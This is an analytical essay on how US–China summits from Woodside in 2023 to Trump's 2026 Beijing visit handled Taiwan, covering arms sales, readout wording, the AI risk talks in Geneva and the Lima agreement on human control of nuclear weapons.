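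The resumption of military contacts had more to do with Taiwan. Beijing had cut high-level military talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, visited the island (Peterson, Sperzel and Shats, *China-Taiwan Weekly Update, November 17, 2023*, 2023). At Woodside the two sides agreed to restart those talks, along with regular meetings on defence policy and on safety at sea, and phone calls between regional commanders. Biden said that accidents happen when contact is broken off in this way (White House, *Remarks by President Biden in a Press Conference*, 2023).

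This is a documented case of linkage, in which Beijing withheld a channel meant to prevent accidents because it objected to an American action on Taiwan. Washington then spent more than a year asking for the channel back, which gave Beijing an opportunity to demand something for restoring it. Neither readout records an American concession on Taiwan in return, although the Chinese one includes a phrase missing from the American one, that contacts would resume "on the basis of equality and respect". Beijing did not promise to keep the channel open in future disputes.

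### The ban that newspapers had predicted

Four days before the summit, Hong Kong's South China Morning Post had forecast a much bigger agreement on AI. *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons*, by Patrick, Magnier and Wang, cited two unnamed sources who said the presidents were about to pledge a ban on AI in autonomous weapons, such as drones, and in the control of nuclear warheads.

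Specialists doubted this before the meeting. In *Xi-Biden meeting expectations and propaganda preparations*, Bishop (2023) wrote that he would be "shocked" by a pledge and had heard that a working group was possible. Semafor's *U.S. and China will likely set up a channel for talks* reported his view that Beijing wanted to use such a group "to complain about tech controls", meaning American limits on exports of advanced technology.

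Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China* (2023) explains why a ban was unlikely. Neither government had shown willingness to accept binding limits on military AI, and US law arguably prevents a president from accepting them without Congress. Beijing tends to define an autonomous weapon as one that has no human oversight and that nobody can switch off after launch, so it could support a ban on such weapons and still build nearly any system a military would want.

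A pledge on nuclear weapons looked easier, but Washington had recently removed a passage on human control of such weapons from its own proposed declaration on military AI because some governments were not ready to endorse it.

A real ban on autonomous drones might have affected weapons that Taiwan could use against an invasion. But the criticism came from the United States, where Fox News' *Biden hands China big win* attacked the expected deal before the leaders met. Taiwan's official statements after the summit did not mention the deal.

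The forecast still influenced accounts of the meeting. Two weeks later, van der Wees (2023) wrote in *The Biden-Xi Meeting at Woodside* that the summit had reportedly led to discussions on regulating AI in nuclear command and control. Either government may have had that in mind, but the only AI talks promised in the readouts were on risk and safety.

### What each side said about Taiwan

The readouts differ much more on Taiwan than on AI:

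| Subject | White House | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One China | "our one China policy has not changed" | The United States "adheres to the one-China policy" |
| Independence | Not mentioned | Biden repeated that he does not support it |
| Settling the dispute | By peaceful means, with no unilateral change by either side | Washington should "support China's peaceful reunification" |
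| Arms sales | Not mentioned | Washington should "stop arming Taiwan" |
| Chinese military activity near Taiwan | Biden called for restraint | Not mentioned |

The American readout does not name the Six Assurances, the Taiwan Relations Act or the three communiqués, so the White House did not single out the Assurances for omission. The readout covered all of them only implicitly, by calling the one-China policy "consistent across decades and administrations". Biden had used much the same language in Bali a year earlier, according to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden in a Press Conference* (2022).

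Still, the short White House text left Taipei without a written American answer to Xi's demand that Biden stop arms sales to Taiwan. Officials gave the answer in separate remarks. TASS's *China tells US to stop arming Taiwan* reports that John Kirby, the National Security Council's spokesman, said Biden had told Xi the arms supplies would continue. The next day, van der Wees reports, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin cited the Taiwan Relations Act when he said the United States would help Taiwan acquire the means to defend itself.

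The White House also left out the phrase "does not support" independence. Biden very probably used it with Xi. In the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials* (2023), held before the summit, officials said they would try to reaffirm it, and TVBS News' *US reiterates stance on Taiwan in bilateral talks* (2023) reports that Kirby repeated it to reporters on the day. Tiezzi, in *The Biden-Xi Summit and Taiwan*, finds the omission curious because the phrase is normally an uncontroversial reassurance. She points to Taiwan's presidential election, which was two months away, and says voters would read anything Biden said about the island as a comment on the candidates.

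When a reporter asked Biden whether the wars in Ukraine and Gaza had changed his earlier commitment to defend Taiwan, he replied that he would not change the one-China policy and that this was "about the extent to which we discussed it".

A senior American official described a longer exchange to Reuters. Xi called Taiwan the most dangerous issue between the two countries. He said he preferred peaceful reunification, then immediately discussed the conditions under which China might use force. When Biden said the United States was determined to maintain peace, Xi answered that peace alone was not enough and that the two sides would eventually have to move "towards resolution more generally".

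The White House readout does not mention Taiwan's election. But Kurt Campbell, Biden's senior adviser on the region, told Taiwanese reporters the day after the summit that Biden had warned Xi not to interfere in the election and had said China should "respect and cooperate with the winner", according to Taiwan News.

### Xi's request for "oppose"

Almost a year later, Reuters reported in *China's Xi pressed Biden to alter language on Taiwan, sources say* (Hunnicutt, Chen and Lee, 2024) that Xi had also asked Biden to change American statements on Taiwan. Xi and his aides wanted the United States to say "we oppose Taiwan independence" instead of saying that it "does not support" independence. His aides repeated the request in the months after the summit. The Biden administration declined and regarded the change as a non-starter.

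The report relies on unnamed American officials, who had an interest in showing that Biden had held firm, and Reuters published it a week before a US presidential election. But good evidence from the Chinese side supports it. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi Speaks to the Press about the Summit Meeting* (2023) records the foreign minister urging the United States, on the day of the meeting, to "oppose 'Taiwan independence'". The formal Chinese readout used weaker wording, asking Washington to honour its commitment of "not supporting" independence. A Chinese foreign policy expert had also told Tiezzi that Beijing's top goal for the summit was an assurance that Washington supported "One China" and opposed independence. When Reuters asked the Chinese foreign ministry about the request, the ministry did not deny making it and referred the question to the American government.

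Before the summit, Chinese officials also asked Biden to state publicly afterwards that the United States supported peaceful unification and did not support independence, according to an NBC News report relayed by Taiwan News. The administration refused, according to Democracy Now!'s *NBC News* (2023). Not supporting independence was already American policy, but endorsing unification would have been new. It would have ended American neutrality on the outcome even without the word "oppose". Beijing's request for a public declaration containing "does not support" may also help explain why the White House kept that phrase out of its readout.

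Biden had other reasons to refuse. Officials from two governments in the region told Hunnicutt and colleagues that they would take "oppose" as a sign of weaker American support for Taiwan's defence and diplomacy. Biden would also have faced an attack in Congress. On 14 November, 22 Republican senators said in a statement that it was "paramount" that the administration "don't give an inch on U.S. policy on Taiwan" (Office of Senator Jim Risch, *Risch, Colleagues*, 2023). They included Marco Rubio, who became Donald Trump's secretary of state in 2025.

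Taiwan was only part of the senators' complaint. In most of the statement they attack economic engagement with China, and they also demand the release of three detained Americans and Chinese commitments on fentanyl. They do not mention AI. They offered no evidence that Biden was planning a concession on Taiwan, and as members of the opposition party they had reason to suspect him of one. Still, they had warned the White House that a change of wording would be politically damaging at home, which was useful to Taipei.

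One of the Reuters sources said Washington had briefed Taiwan at a high level about the Chinese requests. This was a great improvement on 1971, when Taipei learned nothing of what Kissinger told Zhou. The Taipei Times reported that Taiwan's foreign ministry declined to comment when the story became public.

### Why Taipei said thank you

After the summit, on 16 November, Taiwan's foreign ministry spokesman, Jeff Liu, expressed "appreciation and sincere thanks" to Biden for again publicly declaring American support for peace and stability in the strait, according to Central News Agency's *Taiwan thanks Biden for supporting status quo in meeting with Xi* (2023). Liu then went through the White House readout almost line by line, citing American opposition to unilateral changes, the expectation of a peaceful settlement, the world's interest in stability, and the call for Chinese military restraint.

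The Presidential Office thanked Biden too. Its spokeswoman, Lin Yu-chan, urged China not to take military action near the strait or interfere in Taiwan's elections, the Taipei Times reported. Reporters also asked Liu about Xi's reported assurance that China was not preparing an imminent invasion. He said the government had never tried to predict whether or when China might attack, and was concentrating on its defences and on winning international support.

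Such thanks have a practical use. Taiwan cannot sign a communiqué with the United States or publish its own readout of a meeting it did not attend, but it can choose which American statements to repeat and treat them as commitments. By saying that Biden had "again" declared his support, the ministry presented his words as a settled position. If a later president dropped one of those statements, Taipei and its supporters in Congress could quote the earlier version and ask what had changed.

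The ministry also placed Biden's words alongside those of other governments. *MOFA welcomes Biden’s continued support of cross-strait peace* (2023), published by the government news outlet Taiwan Today, lists similar language from that year's Camp David summit with Japan and South Korea, two G7 meetings, and a joint statement with Australia. An American president who abandoned the wording would then depart from positions he shared with allies, as well as from his own.

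The method has a weakness, because Taipei can thank Washington only for what Washington has said. The readout did not mention arms sales or the Six Assurances, so Liu could not repeat a statement on either. *What Do US Indo-Pacific Allies Think of the Biden-Xi Summit?* (The Diplomat, 2023) reports that the ministry separately referred to the administration's "rock-solid security commitment to Taiwan" and its "concrete actions". The ministry was drawing on earlier American statements for reassurance that the readout lacked.

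Official thanks are also poor evidence of how worried officials were, because a ministry that feared a private concession would have had the same reasons to praise the public wording. Tiezzi reads the statement partly as an attempt to prevent stories about American "abandonment" during the election campaign.

### The presidential campaign

Taiwan was to elect a president on 13 January 2024. Vice-President Lai Ching-te was the candidate of the ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which Beijing calls separatist. The opposition KMT described the election as a choice between war and peace, and accused the DPP of getting so close to the United States that it was selling out Taiwan's interests to an unreliable partner. An American shift to "oppose" would therefore have helped the opposition. Dominic Chiu, an analyst at the Eurasia Group quoted by Tiezzi, expected voters to see the shift as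 "a vote of no confidence in the DPP".

Xi had reportedly denied having plans for military action against Taiwan in 2027 or 2035. Lai argued that this exposed the KMT's talk of war and peace as an election lie, according to Zhang's (2023) article in the state-run China Daily, *Taiwan's deputy leader condemned for sensationalizing Taiwan question during election*. Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office accused Lai of quoting the remark out of context. The Chinese government was in an awkward position because official Chinese media had not reported the remark, according to van der Wees.

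The Democratic Progressive Party, whose candidate Beijing least wanted to win, used Biden's warning to Xi in its campaign. On 22 November a party spokesman answered Beijing's criticism by citing Biden's demand that Xi stay out of the election. He presented it as proof that the world supported Taiwan's course.

The opposition parties were more concerned with the coming presidential election. On the day of the summit, the KMT and the smaller Taiwan People's Party agreed to use opinion polls to choose a joint candidate. The deal broke down the following week, as the Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Weekly Update, November 22, 2023* (2023) reported.

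### What analysts worried about

Analysts writing about the summit for Taiwanese readers worried more about Xi's intentions than about an American bargain with China. In an assessment published by the Prospect Foundation, a think tank in Taipei, the former Dutch diplomat Gerrit van der Wees reported the general view that the United States had achieved results without "ceding any ground". He was more troubled by Xi's remark about moving towards "resolution", which he took to mean that Xi no longer accepted the status quo. He also distrusted Xi's denial of invasion plans, because Xi had told President Barack Obama in 2015 that he would not militarise islands in the South China Sea and then militarised them.

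James Lee of Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy, singled out the same remark as "something that would create concern in Taiwan" (Moriyasu, 2023, *Xi comment on 'resolving' Taiwan raises concern, Taipei scholars say*). His colleague Wen-Chin Wu did not expect Biden's evasive answer about defending the island to change Taiwanese opinion much, because Biden had said nothing clearly positive or negative.

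Russell Hsiao, who directs the Global Taiwan Institute in Washington, told The Diplomat that concern about a "grand bargain", in which the United States would give up Taiwan for Chinese concessions elsewhere, was "far less pronounced" than at earlier summits. He attributed this to American reassurances, greater trust between Washington and Taipei, and a US–China rivalry that one meeting was unlikely to change. He worried more that Beijing might use the summit's results to influence Taiwan's election.

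Hsiao was describing the mood in Taipei's government, and the public was less confident. In an Academia Sinica survey released around the time of the summit, about 34 per cent of respondents considered the United States trustworthy, down from over 45 per cent in 2021. For China the figure was 9.3 per cent. Hsin-Hsin Pan, who helped conduct the survey, attributed the fall in trust in the United States to the war in Ukraine and a growing awareness of what a conflict over Taiwan might look like. Scepticism about the United States had therefore grown in Taiwan before Woodside, for reasons largely unrelated to summits.

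### The AI talks in Geneva

American and Chinese officials held the promised AI talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Woodside. According to *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’* (Han, 2024), they planned to explain how each country defined "risk" and "safety", describe what each was doing about AI at home, and exchange views on international governance. An American official said in advance that the talks would not focus on "any particular deliverables" and that he expected no joint statement.

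The meeting did not settle the nuclear question that the South China Morning Post had raised. In September 2024, about 60 governments at a conference in Seoul endorsed a nonbinding document on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. China did not endorse it, and the White House had already disclosed that Beijing refused to make that commitment, according to GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment*. Xi accepted the principle two months later in Lima.

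None of the Taiwanese officials, politicians or scholars who commented on Woodside in these accounts objected to the AI talks. Van der Wees, writing for the Prospect Foundation, mentioned them among the summit's results without criticism. Taiwan had little reason to object to a discussion of definitions that committed neither government to anything. It would have had more at stake if Beijing had used the talks to seek relief from American controls on advanced chips, as Bishop had expected. Xi complained about export controls at Woodside, and Biden replied that the United States would keep preventing its advanced technologies from being used against its own security.

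## The suspended nuclear talks and the Lima agreement of 2024

On 17 July 2024, two months after the Geneva meeting on AI, China suspended its arms-control talks with the United States, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. In November, Xi Jinping nevertheless agreed with Joe Biden in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government's account of the meeting mentions an American concession on Taiwan in return.

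### What China withheld in July

American and Chinese officials had held just one round of the arms-control talks, their first in five years, in Washington on 6 November 2023. The Americans proposed a crisis hotline, notice of missile launches, and steps to avoid clashes in space. On 15 May 2024 Bonnie Jenkins, a senior State Department official, told a Senate committee that China had given no "substantive response" and had declined to meet again, as Liang and Kuramitsu (2024) reported in *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals*.

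At a press conference on 17 July, a reporter from a Chinese state news agency asked foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian about this complaint. Lin answered that the United States had kept selling arms to Taiwan despite repeated protests, which had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" for talks. He said China would therefore "hold off" on another round, and that the United States would have to "respect China's core interests" before talks could resume (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024*, 2024).

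Matthew Miller, the State Department's spokesman, replied the same day that China's approach "undermines strategic stability". He accused Beijing of following Russia in refusing arms control whenever the two sides had other disputes. According to VOA's *PRC Suspends Nuclear Arms Talks With the United States*, he also said that Washington would keep strengthening its regional partners' defences and remained open to measures to reduce the risk of nuclear war.

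Beijing linked the nuclear talks to US arms sales to Taiwan. Washington wanted the talks because the Pentagon expected China to go from 500 operational warheads to 1,000 by 2030, and American officials hoped to learn what the new weapons were for. In exchange for talking, Beijing wanted Washington to stop the arms sales and respect China's "core interests", a phrase vague enough to cover later demands. According to DW's *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024), the Biden administration tried to keep nuclear talks separate from other disputes, a policy known as "compartmentalization". It refused Beijing's terms and went without the talks.

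The sales themselves were modest. Liang (2024), in *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*, lists four packages that the State Department had approved since the November meeting, worth about $1 billion together:

- military electronics and support, $300 million (December 2023)
- more of the same, $75 million (February 2024)
- F-16 spare parts, $300 million (5 June)
- drones and loitering munitions, which circle before diving on a target, $360 million (18 June)

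Congress had also set aside $2 billion in April to help Taiwan pay for American weapons.

China probably had reasons besides these sales for suspending the talks. It had already turned down a second meeting by mid-May, before Washington approved the two June packages that made up well over half of the total. In *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US* (2024), Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, noted that Lin had also complained of other, unnamed American actions. He thought that tariffs, technology restrictions and American military activity near China had all soured the atmosphere. The delegations' aims had also differed in November, when the Americans wanted to learn about China's arsenal and the Chinese wanted a sign that Washington might stop treating China as a strategic competitor. After Chinese and American specialists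 met unofficially in Shanghai four months later, one Chinese participant said that he had "lost heart".

If Kulacki is right, a concession on Taiwan might have gotten Washington another meeting but very little information. That gives Taipei some protection, since even an American president who cared only about nuclear weapons would see this as a bad deal. But a government that doesn't much want talks also loses nothing by asking for a lot in return, so Beijing would probably make the same demand again.

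### The no-first-use proposal

In the same weeks, China was promoting its own nuclear agreement, a no-first-use treaty whose members would promise to use nuclear weapons only if an enemy had used them first. China has made this promise since its first nuclear test in 1964. In 1994 it sent a draft treaty to the United States, Russia, Britain and France, the other four nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises. On 12 July 2024, five days before Lin's announcement, it submitted a new version to a committee preparing the 2026 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

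China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the draft terms as *No-first-use of Nuclear Weapons Initiative* (2024). Each of the five would commit not to use nuclear weapons first against any of the others "at any time and under any circumstances". The treaty would have no end date and allow no reservations, but a country could withdraw if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. China was also willing to accept a political statement instead of a treaty.

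The proposal could affect a war over Taiwan, though it does not mention the island. The United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and it is deliberately unclear about what would provoke it to do so. A Chinese general planning an invasion therefore has to allow for some risk, perhaps very small, of an American nuclear strike on the invasion fleet. A mutual pledge would remove that risk if Beijing believed it. The outcome would then depend on ships, aircraft and conventional missiles, of which China has more near Taiwan than the United States does.

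Some American strategists take seriously the option of using nuclear weapons in such a war. Weaver (2023), in *Role of Nuclear Weapons in Taiwan Crisis*, argued that deterring an attack may in some circumstances require a credible threat to use nuclear weapons first, to offset China's conventional superiority. Kroenig (2023), in *Deliberate Nuclear Use in a War over Taiwan*, described a period in which China might be able to invade before the United States had the conventional forces to stop it, and a president might then choose to use nuclear weapons against the invasion force. William Alberque (2025), writing for the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, concluded that an American pledge could embolden China to start a war over Taiwan.

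The draft gives Taiwan little in return. Its main promise protects only the five parties from one another. The draft also commits them to support a later treaty protecting non-nuclear states, but Beijing does not regard Taiwan as a state.

A mutual pledge would, however, bind China too. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at the National Security Council, said in June 2024 that Washington was particularly worried about how China might use smaller nuclear weapons in a conflict over Taiwan. The Pentagon thought China would turn to nuclear weapons if defeat there gravely threatened Communist Party rule. A pledge that ruled this out would make American intervention less dangerous, and so perhaps more likely. But China already says it will never use nuclear weapons first. Its specialists told the Americans in Shanghai that this would hold even in a war over Taiwan, so on paper nearly all the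 new restraint would fall on the United States.

No-first-use pledges matter only to the extent that governments believe them. Mount (2024), in *No First Use Can Still Help to Reduce US-China Nuclear Risks*, judged that such declarations were unlikely to change a US–China nuclear crisis much, and saw more value in changing military plans and discussing the subject. By the same reasoning, an American pledge would do Taiwan less harm than Alberque feared, because a Chinese commander would not risk an invasion fleet by relying on it.

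American officials objected mainly on grounds other than Taiwan. One State Department official told The Washington Times (2024) that China's "rapid and opaque buildup" cast doubt on its motives, and that the proposal was probably an attempt to deflect blame for China's refusal to hold serious talks. Jenkins had asked why a country committed to no first use would need so many new warheads. Marshall Billingslea, an arms-control envoy in Trump's first administration, came closest to addressing Taiwan when he said a pledge would give other countries an incentive for "non-nuclear aggression".

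Vaddi said the United States would not "shy away" from discussing the idea and suggested that China raise it among the five nuclear powers, whose regular meetings China was about to chair (Liang, 2024, *Biden Arms Policy Stays Course Despite Buildup*). Lin answered Vaddi's wider criticisms on 11 June, saying that China kept its nuclear forces "at the minimum level required by national security" and that Washington was using a supposed Chinese threat as a pretext for enlarging its own arsenal. On 16 October, the 60th anniversary of China's first nuclear test, another spokesperson repeated that Beijing was ready to negotiate.

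Antonio Graceffo, a US-based commentator, argued against the proposal in the Taipei Times (2024) two months before Lima. He wrote that uncertainty about American nuclear use complicates Beijing's planning in much the same way as uncertainty about whether America would defend Taiwan. He was also troubled by Chinese statements on nuclear weapons that call for respect for each country's sovereignty, because Beijing usually means Taiwan when it mentions sovereignty. Graceffo was not speaking for anyone in Taipei.

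### Lima, 16 November 2024

Biden and Xi met in Lima during the 2024 APEC summit, eleven days after Donald Trump won the US presidential election. According to the White House readout, they affirmed that both countries needed to keep "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The English version of the Chinese readout, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), has the same wording, except that the presidents "stressed" the need. The two governments' accounts do not usually match so closely, and their officials had evidently agreed on the sentence in advance.

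Both governments placed the sentence in a passage on AI, although the sentence itself does not mention AI. The White House added that the leaders saw a need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". Beijing left this out of its main readout, but a spokesperson included it a few hours later in a separate account, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024).

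The commitment covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon. A government that let software launch one without a human order would plainly break it, but it does not cover software that warns of an incoming attack, recommends targets or advises a president on how to respond. It also does not define "control", so an officer with four minutes to approve a machine's recommendation would probably count as human control. It places no limits on conventional weapons, including autonomous drones, or on the number of nuclear warheads. Neither president signed anything, and The Washington Times (2024) called the agreement "largely symbolic" because neither country lets the other check whether humans remain in charge.

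Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, made fairly modest claims for the Lima agreement. He told reporters that it was the two countries' first such statement and a place to start, and that he did not think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI. When a reporter asked why China had accepted in Lima what it had refused to endorse in Seoul two months earlier, Sullivan would not speak for Beijing and said only, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside." He also had no assurance that Trump would keep to the agreement, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

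China made a new commitment, but Biden accepted no new restriction, because the United States had already made the same promise on its own and had spent months urging China and Russia to match it. The think tank CNAS, in *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), credits the result to "a year of grinding diplomacy".

Most importantly for Taiwan, the human-control statement, unlike no first use, also leaves an American president free to threaten to use nuclear weapons first against an invasion fleet, and to carry out the threat, as long as a person makes the decision.

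### Xi's red lines

In Lima, Xi named four "red lines" that the United States must not challenge: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's path and political system, and its right to development. He called them "the most important guardrails and safety nets" of the relationship. By that account, avoiding war would depend mainly on Washington respecting Beijing's claims. The Americans had been offering hotlines and launch notifications to prevent war.

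The Chinese spokesperson's account dates Xi's four red lines to the Bali meeting of 2022. In Lima, Xi repeated them to Biden, who had two months left in office, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking China’s Four Red Lines and Its Warning to Trump* treats this as an attempt to set terms for his successor.

Xi also hardened his public request on Taiwan. The Lowy Institute's *Reading between the lines* found that the White House readout largely mirrored the one from Woodside apart from the sentence on human control. On Taiwan, however, both governments' texts had changed:

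| | Woodside, 2023 | Lima, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basis of US one-China policy (US readout) | No documents named | Taiwan Relations Act, three communiqués and Six Assurances |
| Chinese military activity near Taiwan (US readout) | Biden called for restraint | Biden called for an end to "destabilizing" activity |
| Xi's request on independence (Chinese readout) | Honour the commitment of "not supporting" it | "Unequivocally" oppose it |
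| Biden's position on independence (Chinese readout) | Does not support it | Does not support it |

Since Woodside, Chinese officials had been asking Washington to say that it would "oppose" Taiwan independence. In Lima, the request entered the formal record of a presidential meeting, along with a demand that Washington recognise "the true nature" of Lai Ching-te, who had become Taiwan's president in May. Biden again did not say "oppose". He named the Six Assurances, which gave Taipei a written reference to them that it had lacked the year before.

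### Taipei's reaction

Taiwan's foreign ministry thanked Biden on 17 November, as it had after Woodside. Taiwan Today's *MOFA thanks US, Japan for supporting cross-strait peace* (2024) reports that the ministry repeated his opposition to unilateral changes, his expectation of a peaceful settlement and his call for an end to Chinese military activity around the island. The ministry again cited other governments alongside him, this time through a joint statement that the United States, Japan and South Korea had issued two days earlier. It also accused China's foreign ministry of making misleading claims about Taiwan's relations with Washington, the Taipei Times (2024) reported. Neither account reports that the ministry drew attention to the reference to the Six Assurances.

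The Mainland Affairs Council, the government agency for relations with China, concentrated on Xi, calling his remarks untrue and accusing him of trying to restrict Taiwan's ties with Washington, the Central News Agency reported in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan rebuts remarks made by China's Xi at APEC meeting with Biden*. The council blamed Chinese military intimidation and economic coercion for the tension in the strait and called on Beijing to talk to Taiwan's elected government.

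These official statements, as the three outlets reported them, contain no objection to the agreement on nuclear weapons and AI. The outlets did not mention the agreement, although the Taipei Times reported Xi's views on Ukraine and the Korean Peninsula. This is reasonable evidence that the foreign ministry and the council did not think the agreement harmed Taiwan, since both quickly answered anything in the Chinese text that they thought harmful. It is weaker evidence of private opinion in Taipei, where an analyst might have worried that such a statement would lead to larger bargains.

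Both bodies were concerned with what Xi had said about Taiwan and with Chinese military pressure. The coming change of president was harder for them to discuss, because they would soon have to work with Trump's officials. Taiwan had reason to be nervous about the change, because Trump had said in an interview that Taiwan should pay for its defence. A Reuters reporter had asked Lin about the interview on the day China suspended the arms-control talks. The Taipei Times noted Xi's readiness to work with the incoming administration but quoted no Taiwanese official on the subject.

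### How much Lima can show

The Lima agreement is good evidence that Beijing will sometimes agree to a statement about AI and nuclear risk without getting anything on Taiwan. Four months after China blamed arms sales to Taiwan for the end of the nuclear talks, Xi accepted wording that Washington had been urging him to accept, and Biden's public language on Taiwan became slightly firmer at the same meeting. The Geneva talks are further evidence, because China sent officials to them one day before Jenkins told the Senate that China was refusing to meet again about nuclear weapons.

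A secret US concession is possible, given what Nixon and Kissinger promised in private. A concession on wording is unlikely, though, because the Chinese readout shows that Beijing was still asking Washington to publicly "oppose" Taiwan independence. A private promise to slow arms sales would be harder to detect, because neither government would have put it in a readout.

Lima is also a weak guide to later negotiations. Xi had little reason to hold out for a concession on Taiwan, because Biden was about to leave office and Trump could have reversed it within weeks. Beijing might well ask more of a president with years left to serve. The agreement also required little of China, which accepted no inspections, revealed nothing about its arsenal and gave up no weapon it is known to have wanted.

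China would have had to concede more in the arms-control talks, since the Americans were asking about its warheads and plans. Neither side announced in its Lima readout that these talks would resume. In May 2026, just before Trump's visit to Beijing, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) still predicted that the two presidents would avoid the subject.

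## Arms sales and official wording in Trump's talks with Xi, 2025–2026

In the year after he met Xi Jinping in Busan, Donald Trump held back an arms package for Taiwan, discussed it with Xi and called it a bargaining chip. After two summits in 2026, his White House issued fact sheets that did not mention Taiwan. His officials kept saying that policy had not changed. This was true of written policy, as Trump had not repealed any American commitment to Taiwan.

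### Busan and the December 2025 package

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, mainly to calm a trade war. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists Chinese commitments to stop the flow of fentanyl ingredients to the United States, lift export controls on rare earths, and end retaliation against American chipmakers. Before the meeting, Taiwan's foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, said he was not worried that Trump would abandon the island. Trump told reporters afterwards that Taiwan had not come up.

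Taipei had reason to be pleased, because Trump could not concede anything on Taiwan if he did not discuss it. But the truce also gave him a reason not to anger Beijing over Taiwan, since Beijing could respond by tightening its controls on rare earths again. The Taipei Times reported that by April 2026 the trade in rare earths had still not recovered to its level before the controls.

Trump took that risk in December 2025, when his administration approved $11.1 billion of arms for Taiwan, the largest package up to then. China responded with live-fire drills around the island (Mistreanu, 2026, *Trump thinks Taiwan is a ‘very good negotiating chip’ with China*). The trade truce survived, and Xi still received Trump in Beijing the following May. The approval is the best evidence that Trump was willing to arm Taiwan while bargaining with China, but it came before the summits of 2026, when he had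 fewer meetings to protect.

### How the second package stalled

Taiwan is still waiting for a larger package, worth about $14 billion. It includes Patriot missiles, an automated command system and a radar that covers every direction, according to eNCA's *What's holding up Washington's $14bn arms sale to Taiwan?* (2026). All three are meant for the "T-Dome", a layered air-defence network that Taiwan is building to blunt a Chinese missile and air attack. The earlier package was in progress by November 2026, according to ABC News' *Taiwan may take a backseat when Xi and Trump meet* (2026).

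| | December 2025 package | Stalled arms package |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value | $11.1 billion | About $14 billion |
| Known contents | Long-range strike systems, including HIMARS rockets | Patriot missiles, radar, automated command system |
| Congress | Approved in December 2025 | Lawmakers approved it in January 2026, but it needs formal submission by Trump |
| Position in mid-November 2026 | In progress | Stalled |

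A president can stop an arms sale without refusing it. PBS reported that lawmakers approved the $14 billion package in January 2026, but that it could not advance until Trump formally sent it to Congress. He did not send it, and he did not have to announce the delay, justify it legally, or say how long it would last.

Early in 2026 Trump held up the package after pressure from Xi, according to a Bloomberg report carried by the Taipei Times. Trump said he was "talking to him about it" and would decide "pretty soon". The comment alarmed American lawmakers and some officials in Washington and Taipei. American officials had listened to Chinese leaders' complaints about arms sales for decades, but Trump was now saying that he was discussing a particular pending sale with Xi.

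People familiar with the deliberations thought the pause was temporary and the package would go ahead after Trump's trip to Beijing. But Trump's aides did not know how the meeting would go, and Taipei could not get any assurance from the White House about what the two presidents would discuss.

In April Taiwan's deputy foreign minister, François Wu, told Bloomberg that his government's greatest fear was finding Taiwan "on the menu" of the talks between Xi and Trump. Asked whether Washington had assured Taipei that it would not change its wording on Taiwanese independence, he said, "Nothing is 100 percent sure." He added that his government felt comfortable "for now", because Taiwan's semiconductor industry and its investments in the United States gave the two countries a common interest.

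In the published interview, Wu discusses concessions on Taiwan in general and does not mention talks on AI safety or nuclear weapons. The reporters add background on arms sales and the wording on independence.

### What Trump said on 15 May 2026

Trump spoke about arms for Taiwan twice on the last day of the Beijing summit. He made the "negotiating chip" remark in an interview with Bret Baier of Fox News, recorded that morning, in which nobody mentioned the Six Assurances. He dismissed the Assurances later, while taking questions from reporters aboard Air Force One.

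*Bret Baier Interviews Donald Trump in Beijing for Fox News* (2026), published by Senate Democrats, contains the full transcript of the interview. Baier asked whether the weapons were moving forward. Trump said that he had not approved them and might or might not do so, and he would not say what the decision depended on. When Baier suggested that Xi had probably liked the delay, Trump replied that he was holding the package "in abeyance, and it depends on China", and called it "a very good negotiating chip for us, frankly". He valued the package at $12 billion, somewhat below the figure in most news reports. He also said that "nothing has changed" in American policy, and that people in Taiwan should feel neither more nor less secure after the summit.

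On the plane, a reporter pointed out that the United States had pledged in Reagan's 1982 assurances not to consult China on arms sales to Taiwan, but that Trump seemed to have consulted it. "1980s is a long way," Trump answered. According to Senate Democrats' *President Trump Speaks to Reporters On Board Air Force One* (2026), he asked whether he was supposed to tell Xi he could not discuss the subject because of "an agreement that was signed in 1982". He said he and Xi had discussed the arms sales "in great detail" and that he had "made no commitment either way".

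Trump was wrong about the history, since nobody signed the Assurances. He could have used the narrow reading, that Washington had only declined to *agree* to consult Beijing, but he argued instead that the commitment was old. That answer was probably more damaging for Taiwan, because the Assurances depend on each president treating his predecessors' words as current.

Analysts told the Associated Press that the conversation may have violated the Assurances (Newsday, 2026). Trump's account makes this hard to judge. He said that Xi had raised the arms sales and that he himself "didn't say anything about it", which would mean he only listened. A few seconds later he said that they had discussed the sales in detail.

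The more serious statement is the interview's description of arms sales as a "negotiating chip." "It depends on China" could be innocent, because Reagan's memorandum of August 1982 also made arms sales depend on how much of a threat China posed. But a president who will approve or withhold weapons according to what Beijing gives him in return is deciding on grounds that the Taiwan Relations Act excludes.

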